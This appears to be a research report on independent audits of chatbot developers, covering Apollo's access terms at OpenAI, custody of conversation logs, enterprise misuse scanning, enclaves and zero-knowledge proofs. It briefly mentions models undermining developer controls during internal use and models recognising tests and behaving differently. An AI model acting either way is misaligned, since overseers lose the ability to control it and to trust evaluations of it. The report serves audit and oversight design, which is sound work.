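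These terms give readers more information than the August statement, which disclosed only whether any important removal remained unexplained. Under these terms, Apollo can also describe how a removal weakens its case. The ban on removing unfavourable findings is harder to enforce, because OpenAI could object that a damaging passage also contains a trade secret. OpenAI's protocols include a process for resolving disputes, which may help if the two sides disagree about the real reason for an objection.

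A separate rule covers what employees tell Apollo. Apollo cannot publish it until OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' mistakes. However, an employee's account may be the only evidence of something the company never wrote down, and OpenAI can then keep the substance out of the report by refusing to attest.

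Critics said these terms fell short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

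OpenAI can also withhold records from Apollo. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) lists the permitted reasons as technical infeasibility, security risks and the protection of intellectual property. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the list comes from Apollo's announcement. thezvi, who welcomed the agreements as a first step, objected that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Brundage and colleagues consider that kind of check central to an audit.

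By early December, the limits seemed to matter for the results too. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought the restrictions might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. In that case, Apollo's right to describe the limits on its work would matter a great deal, because readers might otherwise take an inconclusive result as reassurance.

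### Trade secrets and users' data

The reported reasons for withholding or removing information mostly concern the company's interests. OpenAI cited intellectual property in August, the negotiators in October worried about trade secrets, and the list for Apollo adds security and technical difficulty but not users' privacy. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* groups its protocols under six headings, none of which refers to users: scope, a secure on-site environment, oversight and disputes, employee discussions, conflicts of interest, and publication. Rules about users' data could still come under the secure environment, or under the general term "confidential information" in a contract.

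This may be partly because the four organisations will mainly study training, tests and the behaviour of models inside the company, and much of that material has nothing to do with customers. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors "training and evaluation data" where an assessment needs it. King and colleagues found that developers commonly train on consumers' chats, so an assessor could come across users' words in that data.

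A developer's employees are also users of its models. Apollo will examine whether models have tried to undermine their developers' controls during internal use, when the people instructing them are presumably OpenAI staff. A transcript of an engineer's working day might include a complaint about a manager or mention a medical appointment. The engineer may want to keep such details from the employer even more than from Apollo.

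If users' privacy were added to the permitted reasons for redaction, a developer could cite it to hide conversations that make its product look bad. Apollo's terms suggest a partial safeguard. An auditor could accept redactions that protect users on condition that it may report how many there were and how they affected its conclusions.

Redaction would protect users only from readers of the published report. If the auditor of the companion chatbot worked under terms like Apollo's, it would read the 12 harmful conversations in the developer's offices. An employee might be watching, and the developer's computers would probably record which files the auditor opened. The developer could learn which 12 accounts had attracted attention before the auditor started writing its report.

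## Who else can hold the records?

If someone other than the developer held the records, the log of which conversations an auditor opened would also be kept outside the developer's offices. The auditor could store the records itself, a business customer could keep them in its own cloud storage, or an independent archive could hold them for many auditors. None of these arrangements removes a copy the developer already has, but they affect who can open the audit copy, who pays for it, whether anyone can check that it has been deleted, and how many people a break-in would expose.

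### The auditor: 19 chat histories

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly at Stanford University, studied what people and chatbots write to each other as a user's beliefs lose touch with reality. Users or their relatives donated the conversations. The usable logs came from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, by their own account or their family's, and contained 391,562 messages, an average of about 20,600 per person. This was academic research rather than an audit of one product, but an auditor with donated conversations would have to protect the same kind of material.

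Between September 2025 and January 2026, volunteers uploaded their conversation logs through a form on Qualtrics, a commercial survey service. The university's ethics board had approved the study, and every question on the form was optional. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people emotionally harmed by AI. With each person's consent, the group had names and other identifiers removed before the researchers saw the logs. The researchers did not receive these people's ages or genders, which ruled out some analyses but also meant they knew less about the people whose logs they read.

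One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot, so a relative presumably donated that log. An auditor who accepts such a donation has the family's consent but not that of the person who wrote the messages.

Moore and colleagues removed identifiers from all the logs before analysing them and decided not to release them in full. They published 28 labels for behaviour in the conversations, the software that applies them, the labels it assigned, and some summaries and quotations. Readers can learn, for example, that 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and that when users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

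Without the logs, however, readers cannot check most of the labels. The researchers compared the software's labels with their own on a sample of 560 messages, using kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The overall kappa was 0.566, close to the 0.613 among the researchers themselves. But it was only 0.08 for the label that marks a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities. A second team would have to read the messages to find out what went wrong, but the researchers cannot publish them without exposing the participants.

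The researchers had 391,562 messages, too many to label by hand, so they used a version of Google's Gemini 3. Google's systems therefore probably processed the whole collection, without names, even though the researchers held the records. An auditor could avoid this by running a freely available model on its own machines, but the labels might be less accurate.

Google and OpenAI also helped fund the study. Both gave credits for using their models, and OpenAI also made a gift. The US National Science Foundation provided a grant. An auditor that stores its own records needs money for secure storage and analysis, and the companies with the most reason to offer it are the ones whose products are being audited.

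### Who donates a conversation

People who hand over their chats differ from people who don't, and this selection bias can distort a rate enormously. Let p be the share of all users whom a chatbot has harmed. Let d₁ be the probability that a harmed user donates, and d₀ the probability that any other user does. The expected share of harmed users among the donors is then approximately:

p·d₁ / (p·d₁ + (1 − p)·d₀)

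Suppose a companion chatbot has encouraged self-harm in 3 of every 10,000 users. If those users are 100 times as likely as others to donate their records, because they are angry or want to warn people, they will make up about 2.9% of donors, 97 times the true rate. If they are only half as likely to donate, because some are ashamed, fear losing their accounts or have died, the auditor will find about 1.5 cases per 10,000 donors.

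Collecting more donations reduces random error but leaves the ratio of d₁ to d₀ unchanged. To estimate that ratio, the auditor needs information about the people who did not donate, and the developer's logs are usually the best source.

The Stanford study recruited people who reported harm, and the researchers then excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. The 15.5% figure therefore describes these 19 people and is not an estimate for chatbot users in general. The researchers also acknowledge that a log often omits part of a user's history.

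Donated conversations are much better at showing how harm develops. The Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of technology, gives the example of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Court filings show that he began using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it over the following months. The public knows this only because his family sued. The center advised the family's lawyers, so it is not neutral, but it seems to be right that no single session would have revealed the change and that researchers need to follow the same person across many sessions.

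The center describes two ways researchers try to manage without developers' logs, and finds both unsatisfactory. The first is to use real conversations, either by gathering them, which is slow and expensive, or by taking them from a public collection such as WildChat. WildChat's conversations are of uncertain origin, many involve obsolete models, and all come from people who were willing to publish their chats. The second is to have one AI system play the user while another replies. Nobody can tell whether these simulations resemble real conversations without a large set of real ones for comparison, and models are increasingly able to recognise a test and behave differently.

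An advantage of donation is that developers cannot easily block it. Betsy Masiello, whose firm advises several AI companies, argues in *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation* (2025) that researchers could start at once, since many chatbots already let users export their logs. She considers chatbot data simpler to share than social media data because a conversation involves no other user, although it may well describe the user's partner or child.

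Developers could make donation easier by adding a button for it, as the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, suggested in 2024. A button might reduce selection bias by bringing in people who would never export a file. But the developer would also learn exactly who had donated, which it wouldn't necessarily learn if people uploaded their files to the auditor.

### What users think of the custodian

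Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* and found no sign that users would prefer a university or a hospital to hold their conversations rather than a technology company. Most respondents (82%) rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Nearly half had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, and about a quarter had used it for mental health support.

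Each respondent read 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details: who received the conversations, where the recipient was based, the purpose, which conversations were included, whether the user was asked or told, whether the data was anonymised, and whether personal information was removed. Respondents rated how appropriate the sharing was in each scenario, from 0 to 100.

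Three details affected the ratings: asking for consent in advance, anonymising the conversations and removing personal information. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital, an insurer, a university researcher or a big technology company. The purpose also made no detectable difference, even when it was to study the risks of AI to society.

The safeguards had small effects. The researchers estimated that a scenario in which a US hospital received all of a user's conversations to improve people's experience of AI would score about 41 with all three safeguards and about 34 with none. Both scores are below the neutral point of 50, so the average respondent disapproved of the sharing even with all the safeguards.

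The scenarios were hypothetical, and people who read 30 similar paragraphs may stop noticing who the recipient is. The scenarios also said that the user was asked for consent, but not that they gave it, and people who had actually agreed might be much more comfortable. Still, an auditor should not expect users to be reassured just because someone other than the developer holds the records.

### The 30-day rule

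A business customer may hold records that neither the developer nor the auditor has. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each built a system in which software checks a customer's conversations for misuse while they stay in storage the customer controls.

Anthropic's system grew out of the 30-day retention rule that led ARC Prize to withhold its hidden puzzles from Claude Fable 5. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and applied even to businesses that previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Each variation looks unremarkable alone, but the stored records should help to reveal the attack.

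The rule came with limits on access. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when automated systems flag something, and each access goes into a log they cannot alter. Anthropic automatically deletes the conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

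Many regulated businesses still could not accept this. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a company that adds another holder of sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Some companies also have rules about who may see legally privileged documents or drug safety reports. The businesses wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own employees.

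### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026 and says it designed the system with more than 100 customers. One group of banks helped to define who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that a public beta opened in November. It covers Anthropic's own platform, Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. For Bloomberg, Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, adds details from Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models. With every option switched on, the system works as follows:

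1. The customer sends a prompt, and Claude answers it.
2. The prompt and answer go to the customer's own cloud storage, where the customer encrypts them with its own keys. The customer must keep them for 30 days. Anthropic says that neither it nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer.
3. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud company, carries out occasional 15-minute scans of the stored text. It looks for patterns such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen logins, and AI agents that exceed their users' intentions.
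4. If the software detects a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security staff. The case contains no prompts or responses, though the alert gives details about the related records.
5. Anthropic also receives an alert, but cannot open the records. The customer's staff investigate and decide how to respond.

The September announcement described flags going directly to the customer. Only Turow's account in November mentioned that Anthropic would also get an alert in the last step. Anthropic may therefore learn that something happened at a particular business, but not what anyone wrote.

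When a customer controls the keys, people at Anthropic and the cloud company cannot read the text, but some software still can. Claude has to read a prompt to answer it, and the scanning software has to read the stored text to find a pattern. The customer can inspect its own storage and access logs, but it has to take Anthropic's word that no other copy exists.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards offers customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options, so an auditor who hears that a business uses it still has to ask which of them the business has turned on.

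Anthropic charges nothing for the system. The customer pays its cloud company to store and move the data, a cost that Turow expects to be "immaterial" beside its other cloud fees. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that the customer also has to pay people to deal with the alerts, and that Anthropic has not disclosed how long a period the software examines at once. An attacker who spaced requests far enough apart might escape notice.

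### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed a similar system on 19 August 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. A company representative gave Axios an example of what the system should catch (*OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*). Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

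OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes storing conversations either on infrastructure that the customer controls or with OpenAI, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. In both cases, automated systems examine related conversations together. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

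OpenAI can use that limited signal to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer can then investigate using its own records and, if it appeals, choose which ones to show OpenAI. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review them and report them as the law requires.

OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September. By late November, its developer documentation included the system and required customers who combined it with zero data retention to set up their own storage. A customer can lose custody if OpenAI withdraws zero data retention for particular models, which the documentation allows with advance written notice. OpenAI may then keep the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. Staff cannot review those logs unless the law requires it. OpenAI can go further and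 let staff read content that its software has flagged if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

Such clauses matter to an auditor testing for dangerous behaviour, because its prompts can resemble misuse. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company offers zero data retention for customers' internal business applications until its own system is fully available. It similarly reserves the right to change or withdraw this offer, including in response to misuse.

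### From misuse monitoring to an audit

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing are the developers' own tools for catching misuse, not outside audits. They are relevant because they let one party store the conversations while another receives a limited safety signal about them, though the same party usually does both.

To turn this into an audit, the auditor would need to add its own checks for chatbots that harm their users, because the published descriptions focus on misuse and on agents that exceed their authority. The customer would also have to agree to run the auditor's software or admit its staff. The audit would still miss most of the people discussed so far, because OpenAI's system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans and Anthropic designed its system for businesses.

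The business customer also has a stake in what an audit finds. Suppose a small company built the companion chatbot on Claude and stored the conversations itself. It would know its users' names and payment details, which Anthropic might not. If an auditor flagged 12 conversations, the company could identify the users immediately, and it would have its own reasons to close their accounts or dispute the finding.

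A customer that holds the records could delete an embarrassing conversation before the auditor arrives. If the developer also kept logs, the auditor could compare the two sets. Zero data retention best protects users from the developer, but it leaves the auditor no second set to compare, which makes it harder to discover that the customer's records are incomplete.

### A neutral archive

An independent archive would have no product to defend, and it could receive conversations from users, developers or business customers. Approved auditors could then study them in a clean room, a controlled computing environment from which researchers cannot take copies of the records. Typically, a researcher applies with a stated purpose, logs in to the archive's system, and runs the analysis there. Staff check the results for personal information before releasing them.

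Nicholas (2024) suggested clean rooms for chat logs in *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology. He wrote that AI companies then offered researchers no access to information about how people used their products. He considered three remedies: data donated by users, statistics published by companies, and direct access to logs.

Nicholas thought direct access carried the greatest privacy risk. Clean rooms and similar techniques might reduce that risk, but perhaps not enough to justify direct access. He also expected companies to resist, because the logs could reveal unsavoury uses of their products and a competitor who obtained them could use the responses to build a cheap imitation. He recommended that companies try larger programmes for sharing data with researchers.

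Medicine has more experience with this kind of custody. The Center for Humane Technology points to UK Biobank, which follows the health of half a million volunteers and is open to approved researchers worldwide. The European Genome-phenome Archive shares genetic and clinical data from thousands of studies only on terms that match the participants' consent. In the US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel System, hospitals and insurers keep their own records, and researchers send in questions and receive only the answers.

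Sentinel's design would suit an auditor who wanted a rate and already knew what to count. It would be much less useful for discovering an unfamiliar kind of harm, or for checking whether software had misread a joke as a threat, because the auditor would never see a conversation. A clean room can let the auditor read conversations. It would also let a second team re-examine a doubtful label, such as the one with an agreement of 0.08 in the Stanford study, without the researchers publishing anyone's messages.

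An archive could also make auditors less dependent on a developer's goodwill. The Center for Humane Technology describes existing research partnerships with AI companies as one-off and time-limited, and says researchers need contacts inside a company even to ask for one. If an archive decided who got access, a developer could not punish an auditor for an unflattering report by refusing their next request.

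For chatbot conversations, this remains a proposal. The Center for Humane Technology is still asking researchers what data they need. Moore and colleagues want companies to share records of harm with authorities through secure repositories, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. In Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, four members of their team also call for outside auditors to have access to the models themselves. An auditor with that access can test how a chatbot might behave, but cannot find out how often real users encounter the behaviour.

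An archive has the same faults as the records it receives. If users supply the conversations, the selection bias remains. If developers supply them, someone has to check that they have not withheld the worst ones. Funding is also unsettled, and an archive that depended on developers' donations could find it difficult to refuse their requests.

| Custodian | Who can open the records | Who pays | How anyone could check deletion | What a breach would expose |
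|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Its staff, and possibly a company whose AI model it uses to read them | Whoever funds the audit | An ethics board or outside inspector could examine its storage; donors have to trust it | A few people in great detail, perhaps with labels marking the most painful passages |
| Business customer | Staff it authorises, and the developer's scanning software | The customer | The customer can inspect its own storage, but not the developer's | Recent conversations of everyone who uses its product, plus its own business secrets |
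| Neutral archive | Its staff, and approved researchers under supervision | Not settled | An outside inspector could compare its storage with its deletion records | Conversations from many people and perhaps several products |

A large archive is a tempting target for attackers, but carelessness can expose records without any attack. Tran and colleagues cite WotNot, a chatbot provider that left more than 340,000 private chat logs in an unprotected cloud system in 2024.

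An archive can reduce the damage from a break-in by leaving some information with someone else. It could hold the text of the 12 harmful conversations while a separate body held the codes that connect each conversation to an account. An intruder would then get the conversations but not the list of accounts. The Human Line Project played a similar part in the Stanford study by having identifiers removed before the researchers received the logs.

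The archive would still have a log of every conversation the auditor opened, and repeated visits to the same 12 would be easy to notice. An archive has less reason than a developer to exploit that information. But if developers supplied the data, they might ask to see the log as a security measure, so the auditor's contract would have to forbid the archive from sharing it.

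## Can software check the records without showing them to anyone?

Software could search the conversations and give the auditor only an agreed result, such as the number of harmful replies. The auditor would then open no conversations, so the archive could not keep a revealing log of which ones they had opened. With a remote query, the developer runs the auditor's code on its own server and sends back the answer. With a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor runs the code on data that the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer computes the result and proves mathematically that it did so correctly, without revealing the data.

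### Remote queries

OpenMined, a non-profit, develops PySyft, free software for answering questions about data that the person asking cannot see. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains how an auditor could use it to study the log of an AI system's users:

1. The developer sets up a server and loads it with the real log and a mock log, which has the same structure but contains invented data.
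2. The auditor downloads the mock log and uses it to write and test some code.
3. The auditor submits the code to the developer as a proposed question.
4. The developer reads the code and approves or rejects it.
5. If the developer approves, the server runs the code on the real log, and the auditor downloads the answer.

PySyft lets the auditor write code to answer any question the owner will accept, whereas an ordinary API offers only the functions its owner has built. The auditor also doesn't have to travel to the owner's offices.

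The Christchurch Call, a coalition formed after the 2019 terrorist attack on two mosques in New Zealand, used PySyft to study social media rather than chatbots. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how the French video platform Dailymotion loaded data on how strongly its algorithm recommended each video. Outside researchers proposed to test whether the algorithm favoured suggestive videos. Dailymotion reviewed their code and let it run, and the researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Because the researchers never saw the data, the project did not need an extensive legal review.

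LinkedIn opened a larger dataset. According to OpenDP, a project that makes privacy software, the dataset had about 70 million rows, each recording the top-ranked post in a user's feed during one session. LinkedIn required every query to use differential privacy, which limits how much an answer can reveal about any one person, and LinkedIn set that limit.

The UK government's case study *OpenMined* reports that four outside researchers sent queries to LinkedIn and Dailymotion before the project's first phase ended in November 2023. One researcher first produced basic statistics about both datasets for the others to build on. Beers and Toner also mention a similar collaboration with Twitter, but the case study lists only the LinkedIn and Dailymotion deployments.

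Neither account mentions a query that failed or a question that a company rejected. The only limitation the case study mentions is that nobody could yet try PySyft on private data without OpenMined's help. Both accounts come from people close to the project. The case study explains the design in the first person, so OpenMined probably wrote it. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists Beers and Toner's research centre at Georgetown University among the early funders and supporters of PySyft.

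A remote query proves very little to an auditor who distrusts the developer, because the developer owns the server and could run different code or delete embarrassing conversations before loading the log. Beers and Toner suggest that future versions might prevent developers from deleting logs or replacing the model under audit with another.

The developer also reads the auditor's code. Suppose the auditor of the companion chatbot submits a program that counts the users the chatbot encouraged to harm themselves, and the answer is 12. Even though the auditor never sees the conversations, the developer can change a line of the program so that it prints the account numbers, run it again, and learn which users the auditor counted.

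### Secure enclaves

An enclave can hide the conversations from the auditor and the auditor's criteria from the developer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the chip makes this possible. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign statements about the software it is running. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. A separate, temporary key encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, and the chip destroys this key when the enclave stops.

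Two parties who distrust each other can use such a chip as a neutral auditor in a box. For the companion chatbot, the process could work like this:

1. The auditor and the developer sign a plan that lists the inputs, the code and the permitted outputs. Here the inputs are the conversations of 40,000 users and the auditor's grading instructions. The code has a language model apply the instructions to each conversation, and the only output is a count.
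2. The enclave loads the code and issues a signed report containing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. Both sides compare this with the hash of the code they agreed on. Each also sends the enclave a fresh random number to include in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
3. Each side encrypts its data with a key that only this enclave can unlock, then sends it.
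4. The enclave runs the code, releases the count and shuts down.

The hash is useful only if both sides know what the code does. Trask and colleagues therefore want anyone to be able to rebuild the software from its public source and get the same hash. One person who rebuilds it and gets a different hash is enough to reveal a substitution.

The language model in the enclave can still make mistakes. If the model is freely available, the developer could also test wording on its own copy until it found text that makes the model miss harmful replies. The developer could then add that text to the conversations before submitting them, and the enclave would correctly run the agreed code on altered records.

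### Two trials with AI models

The main trials of enclaves for AI evaluation tested models on prepared questions and did not search users' conversations. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The trial used the old language model GPT-2 and five rows from a set of biology questions, both public, as stand-ins for secret material.

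Creating and approving the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Participants also faced a lot of technical detail, and some wanted a simple sign of security like the lock icon in a web browser.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test with real secrets on both sides. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that compiles AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. The enclave largely solved the mutual privacy problem for these tests. According to OpenMined, neither evaluator saw the model's weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the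 prompts nor the responses.

Seven months earlier, Brundage and colleagues had written that such methods needed to become much more efficient before they would be viable for frontier models. The Gemini pilot is encouraging, but Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models. A much larger model has to run on many chips, and according to the report on the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between those chips might leak information about the model.

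*Double Blind Evals* describes a design in which the evaluator receives aggregate metrics. An auditor who sees only a pass rate could mistake refusals for inability, as would have happened in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test. A good plan would therefore permit extra outputs, such as the number of refusals, or let the auditor read the responses while hiding them from the developer.

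### Trust in the chip

An enclave's protection depends on the company that makes the chip and the company that operates the machine. Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that these two would have to collude to defeat it, assuming the software has no flaws. In the Gemini pilot, Google's cloud business operated the machine and Google DeepMind owned the model, so the evaluators had to rely on the chip makers not to collude with Google. They would have been better protected if an unrelated company had operated the machine.

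Chips can also have flaws. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, cite several attacks on enclaves that other researchers have discovered. They suggest running the same audit on enclaves from different manufacturers, so that readers can choose which one to trust. That makes the result more credible but the data less safe, because a flaw in any one of the enclaves could expose the conversations.

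### The cost of an enclave

Schnabl and colleagues measured the overhead of an enclave by running three standard tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a small public language model. Their enclave could use only an ordinary processor (CPU), not the graphics processor (GPU) that normally runs such models. They compared it with the same number of CPU cores outside an enclave and with a GPU.

| Where the model ran | Cost per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) | Tokens per second |
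|---|---|---|
| CPU, in an enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| CPU, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The paper's introduction puts the enclave's cost at 2.2 times that of a CPU and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The first figure matches the table, but the second is the ratio of the CPU's cost to the GPU's, both without an enclave. By the table's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

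These prices would still be affordable for a small audit. If the auditor of the companion chatbot sent 300 prompts and each reply took 200 tokens, the run would cost about $3.50 and take nine hours in the enclave, or cost about seven cents and take five minutes on the GPU. Searching the conversations of 40,000 users would be far more expensive.

The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. An auditor who tests a compressed model may miss faults in the version people use, or find faults that version doesn't have.

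Newer chips should remove most of the extra cost. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU enclave to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary processing. *Double Blind Evals* cites a computing overhead of less than 5% for the type of GPU used in the Gemini pilot.

*Attestable Audits* also proposes a way for users to check that they are talking to the model the auditor tested. After an audit, the enclave publishes a signed record that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the audit code and the test data. When a user opens a chat, another enclave checks the model's hash against this record before loading the model. However, the developer would have to run its public service in enclaves as well.

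### Zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can also prove that a result is correct without a special chip. Let D be its log of conversations, w the model's weights, and F the calculation the auditor wants.

1. The developer publishes a commitment, c = Commit(D, w, r), where r is a random number. The commitment is a short string that reveals neither D nor w, but the developer cannot later pretend that it came from different data or weights.
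2. The auditor and the developer agree on F.
3. The developer calculates R = F(D, w) and produces a proof.
4. The auditor uses c, F and R to check the proof, without seeing D or w.

The proof shows that the developer knows some D, w and r that produce both the published commitment and the result R. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from June 2026, describes research systems that use this approach to check where a model came from or which data it used. It also covers a system that proves a developer followed a fairness rule while training a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions.

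Proofs about large models remain expensive. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) put the cost of proving how a developer had trained one small image classifier at $2,417. An older method has several computers share an encrypted calculation and assumes that they all follow the rules. With that method, moving the data alone would have cost $475,234.

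*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports much faster proofs for models that make predictions from tables of data. The developer can produce a proof in less than a second, and the auditor can check it in 135 to 327 milliseconds. The same system handled an image classifier with millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Even the small language model in *Attestable Audits* is far larger, with about eight billion parameters. Full proofs still take several orders of magnitude longer than running a model normally.

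A developer could save time by proving only a random sample of its results. If α is the share it proves, P the time for a result with a proof and Q the time for one without, the average time per result is:

α·P + (1 − α)·Q

Sampling works badly for rare harms. Suppose software classifies all 40,000 users, and the developer falsely changes the 12 harmful results to harmless. If the auditor then demands proofs for a random 1% of the results, the chance of missing all 12 changes is 0.99¹², or about 89%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the auditor would need proofs for about 22% of the results.

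Even a complete proof cannot show that the developer committed to the whole log. A developer could delete the worst conversations, commit to the rest, and prove that the remaining ones contained no encouragement of self-harm. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say a full audit also needs proof that the developer retrieved valid data and prepared it correctly. Publishing a commitment every day would make it harder to remove a conversation months later, but the developer would need a way to account for chats that users had deleted.

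### When a permitted answer identifies someone

A perfectly secure system can still expose a person if the agreed answers reveal too much. Suppose the auditor asks how many users the chatbot encouraged to harm themselves, and the answer is 12. The auditor then asks how many of those users live outside a particular village, and the answer is 11. Anyone who sees both answers can work out that exactly one of the 12 lives in the village.

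Whoever approves the questions therefore has to compare each new one with every earlier answer. Adding noise or refusing to report small numbers can reduce this risk, but the auditor and the developer have to write those rules into the code. The enclave or the proof shows only that the agreed calculation took place, not whether it was a good idea.

Even if the software answers only yes or no, an auditor can identify a user by asking enough questions. Sixteen answers can distinguish 2¹⁶, or 65,536, people, which is enough to single out one of 40,000 users. For example, the auditor could ask whether the first flagged account number is in the upper half of the list, then keep halving the range.

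A reviewer would notice such questions in plain code, but might not be able to read all of the code, because both sides may want to hide parts of theirs inside an enclave. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose limiting the hidden parts to functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This would stop the code from copying a conversation to another computer. But the code could still hide an account number in the last digits of a permitted result, so the plan should also specify how many digits to release.

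### When the developer refuses a question

A developer can use the same approval process to protect itself from embarrassment. Beers and Toner note that PySyft had always let model owners approve or reject every question. In the Gemini design, code runs only when both sides approve it, and whoever sets up the enclave can turn it off. A developer can also decline to produce a zero-knowledge proof.

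If an auditor asks how often the chatbot encouraged self-harm among 15-year-olds in one town, the developer can reasonably refuse because the answer might identify a child. But it could give the same reason for refusing a question about all teenagers when its real concern is that the result will look bad. A company with LinkedIn's power to set the privacy limits could also refuse less obviously, by approving a question but requiring so much noise in the answer that 12 cases would be undetectable.

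Beers and Toner think legislation may have to compel companies to answer important questions. A contract could partly serve the same purpose by letting the auditor publish the questions the developer refused, along with the developer's reasons. Apollo Research has a similar right to report when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said. The auditor would have to word the list carefully, because a very specific question can itself reveal whom it is about.

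### What restricted access costs an auditor

An auditor who accepts restrictions needs to know how much they weaken the audit's conclusions. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this for three tasks. For each task, they trained a small neural network to act as the auditor and varied its size, the number of queries or transcripts it received, and how much it could see of the model under audit. It first saw only the model's answers, then also the probabilities the model had assigned to those answers, and finally also the calculations in the model's hidden layers, which are the steps between a question and its answer.

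The score for detecting manipulation and lies is the probability that the auditor rates a randomly chosen bad response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Effect of seeing more of the model | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10, if the auditor's network was large enough |
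| Detect when a developer answers one query with the model's response to another | Average score rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Little improvement beyond about 100 queries per model |
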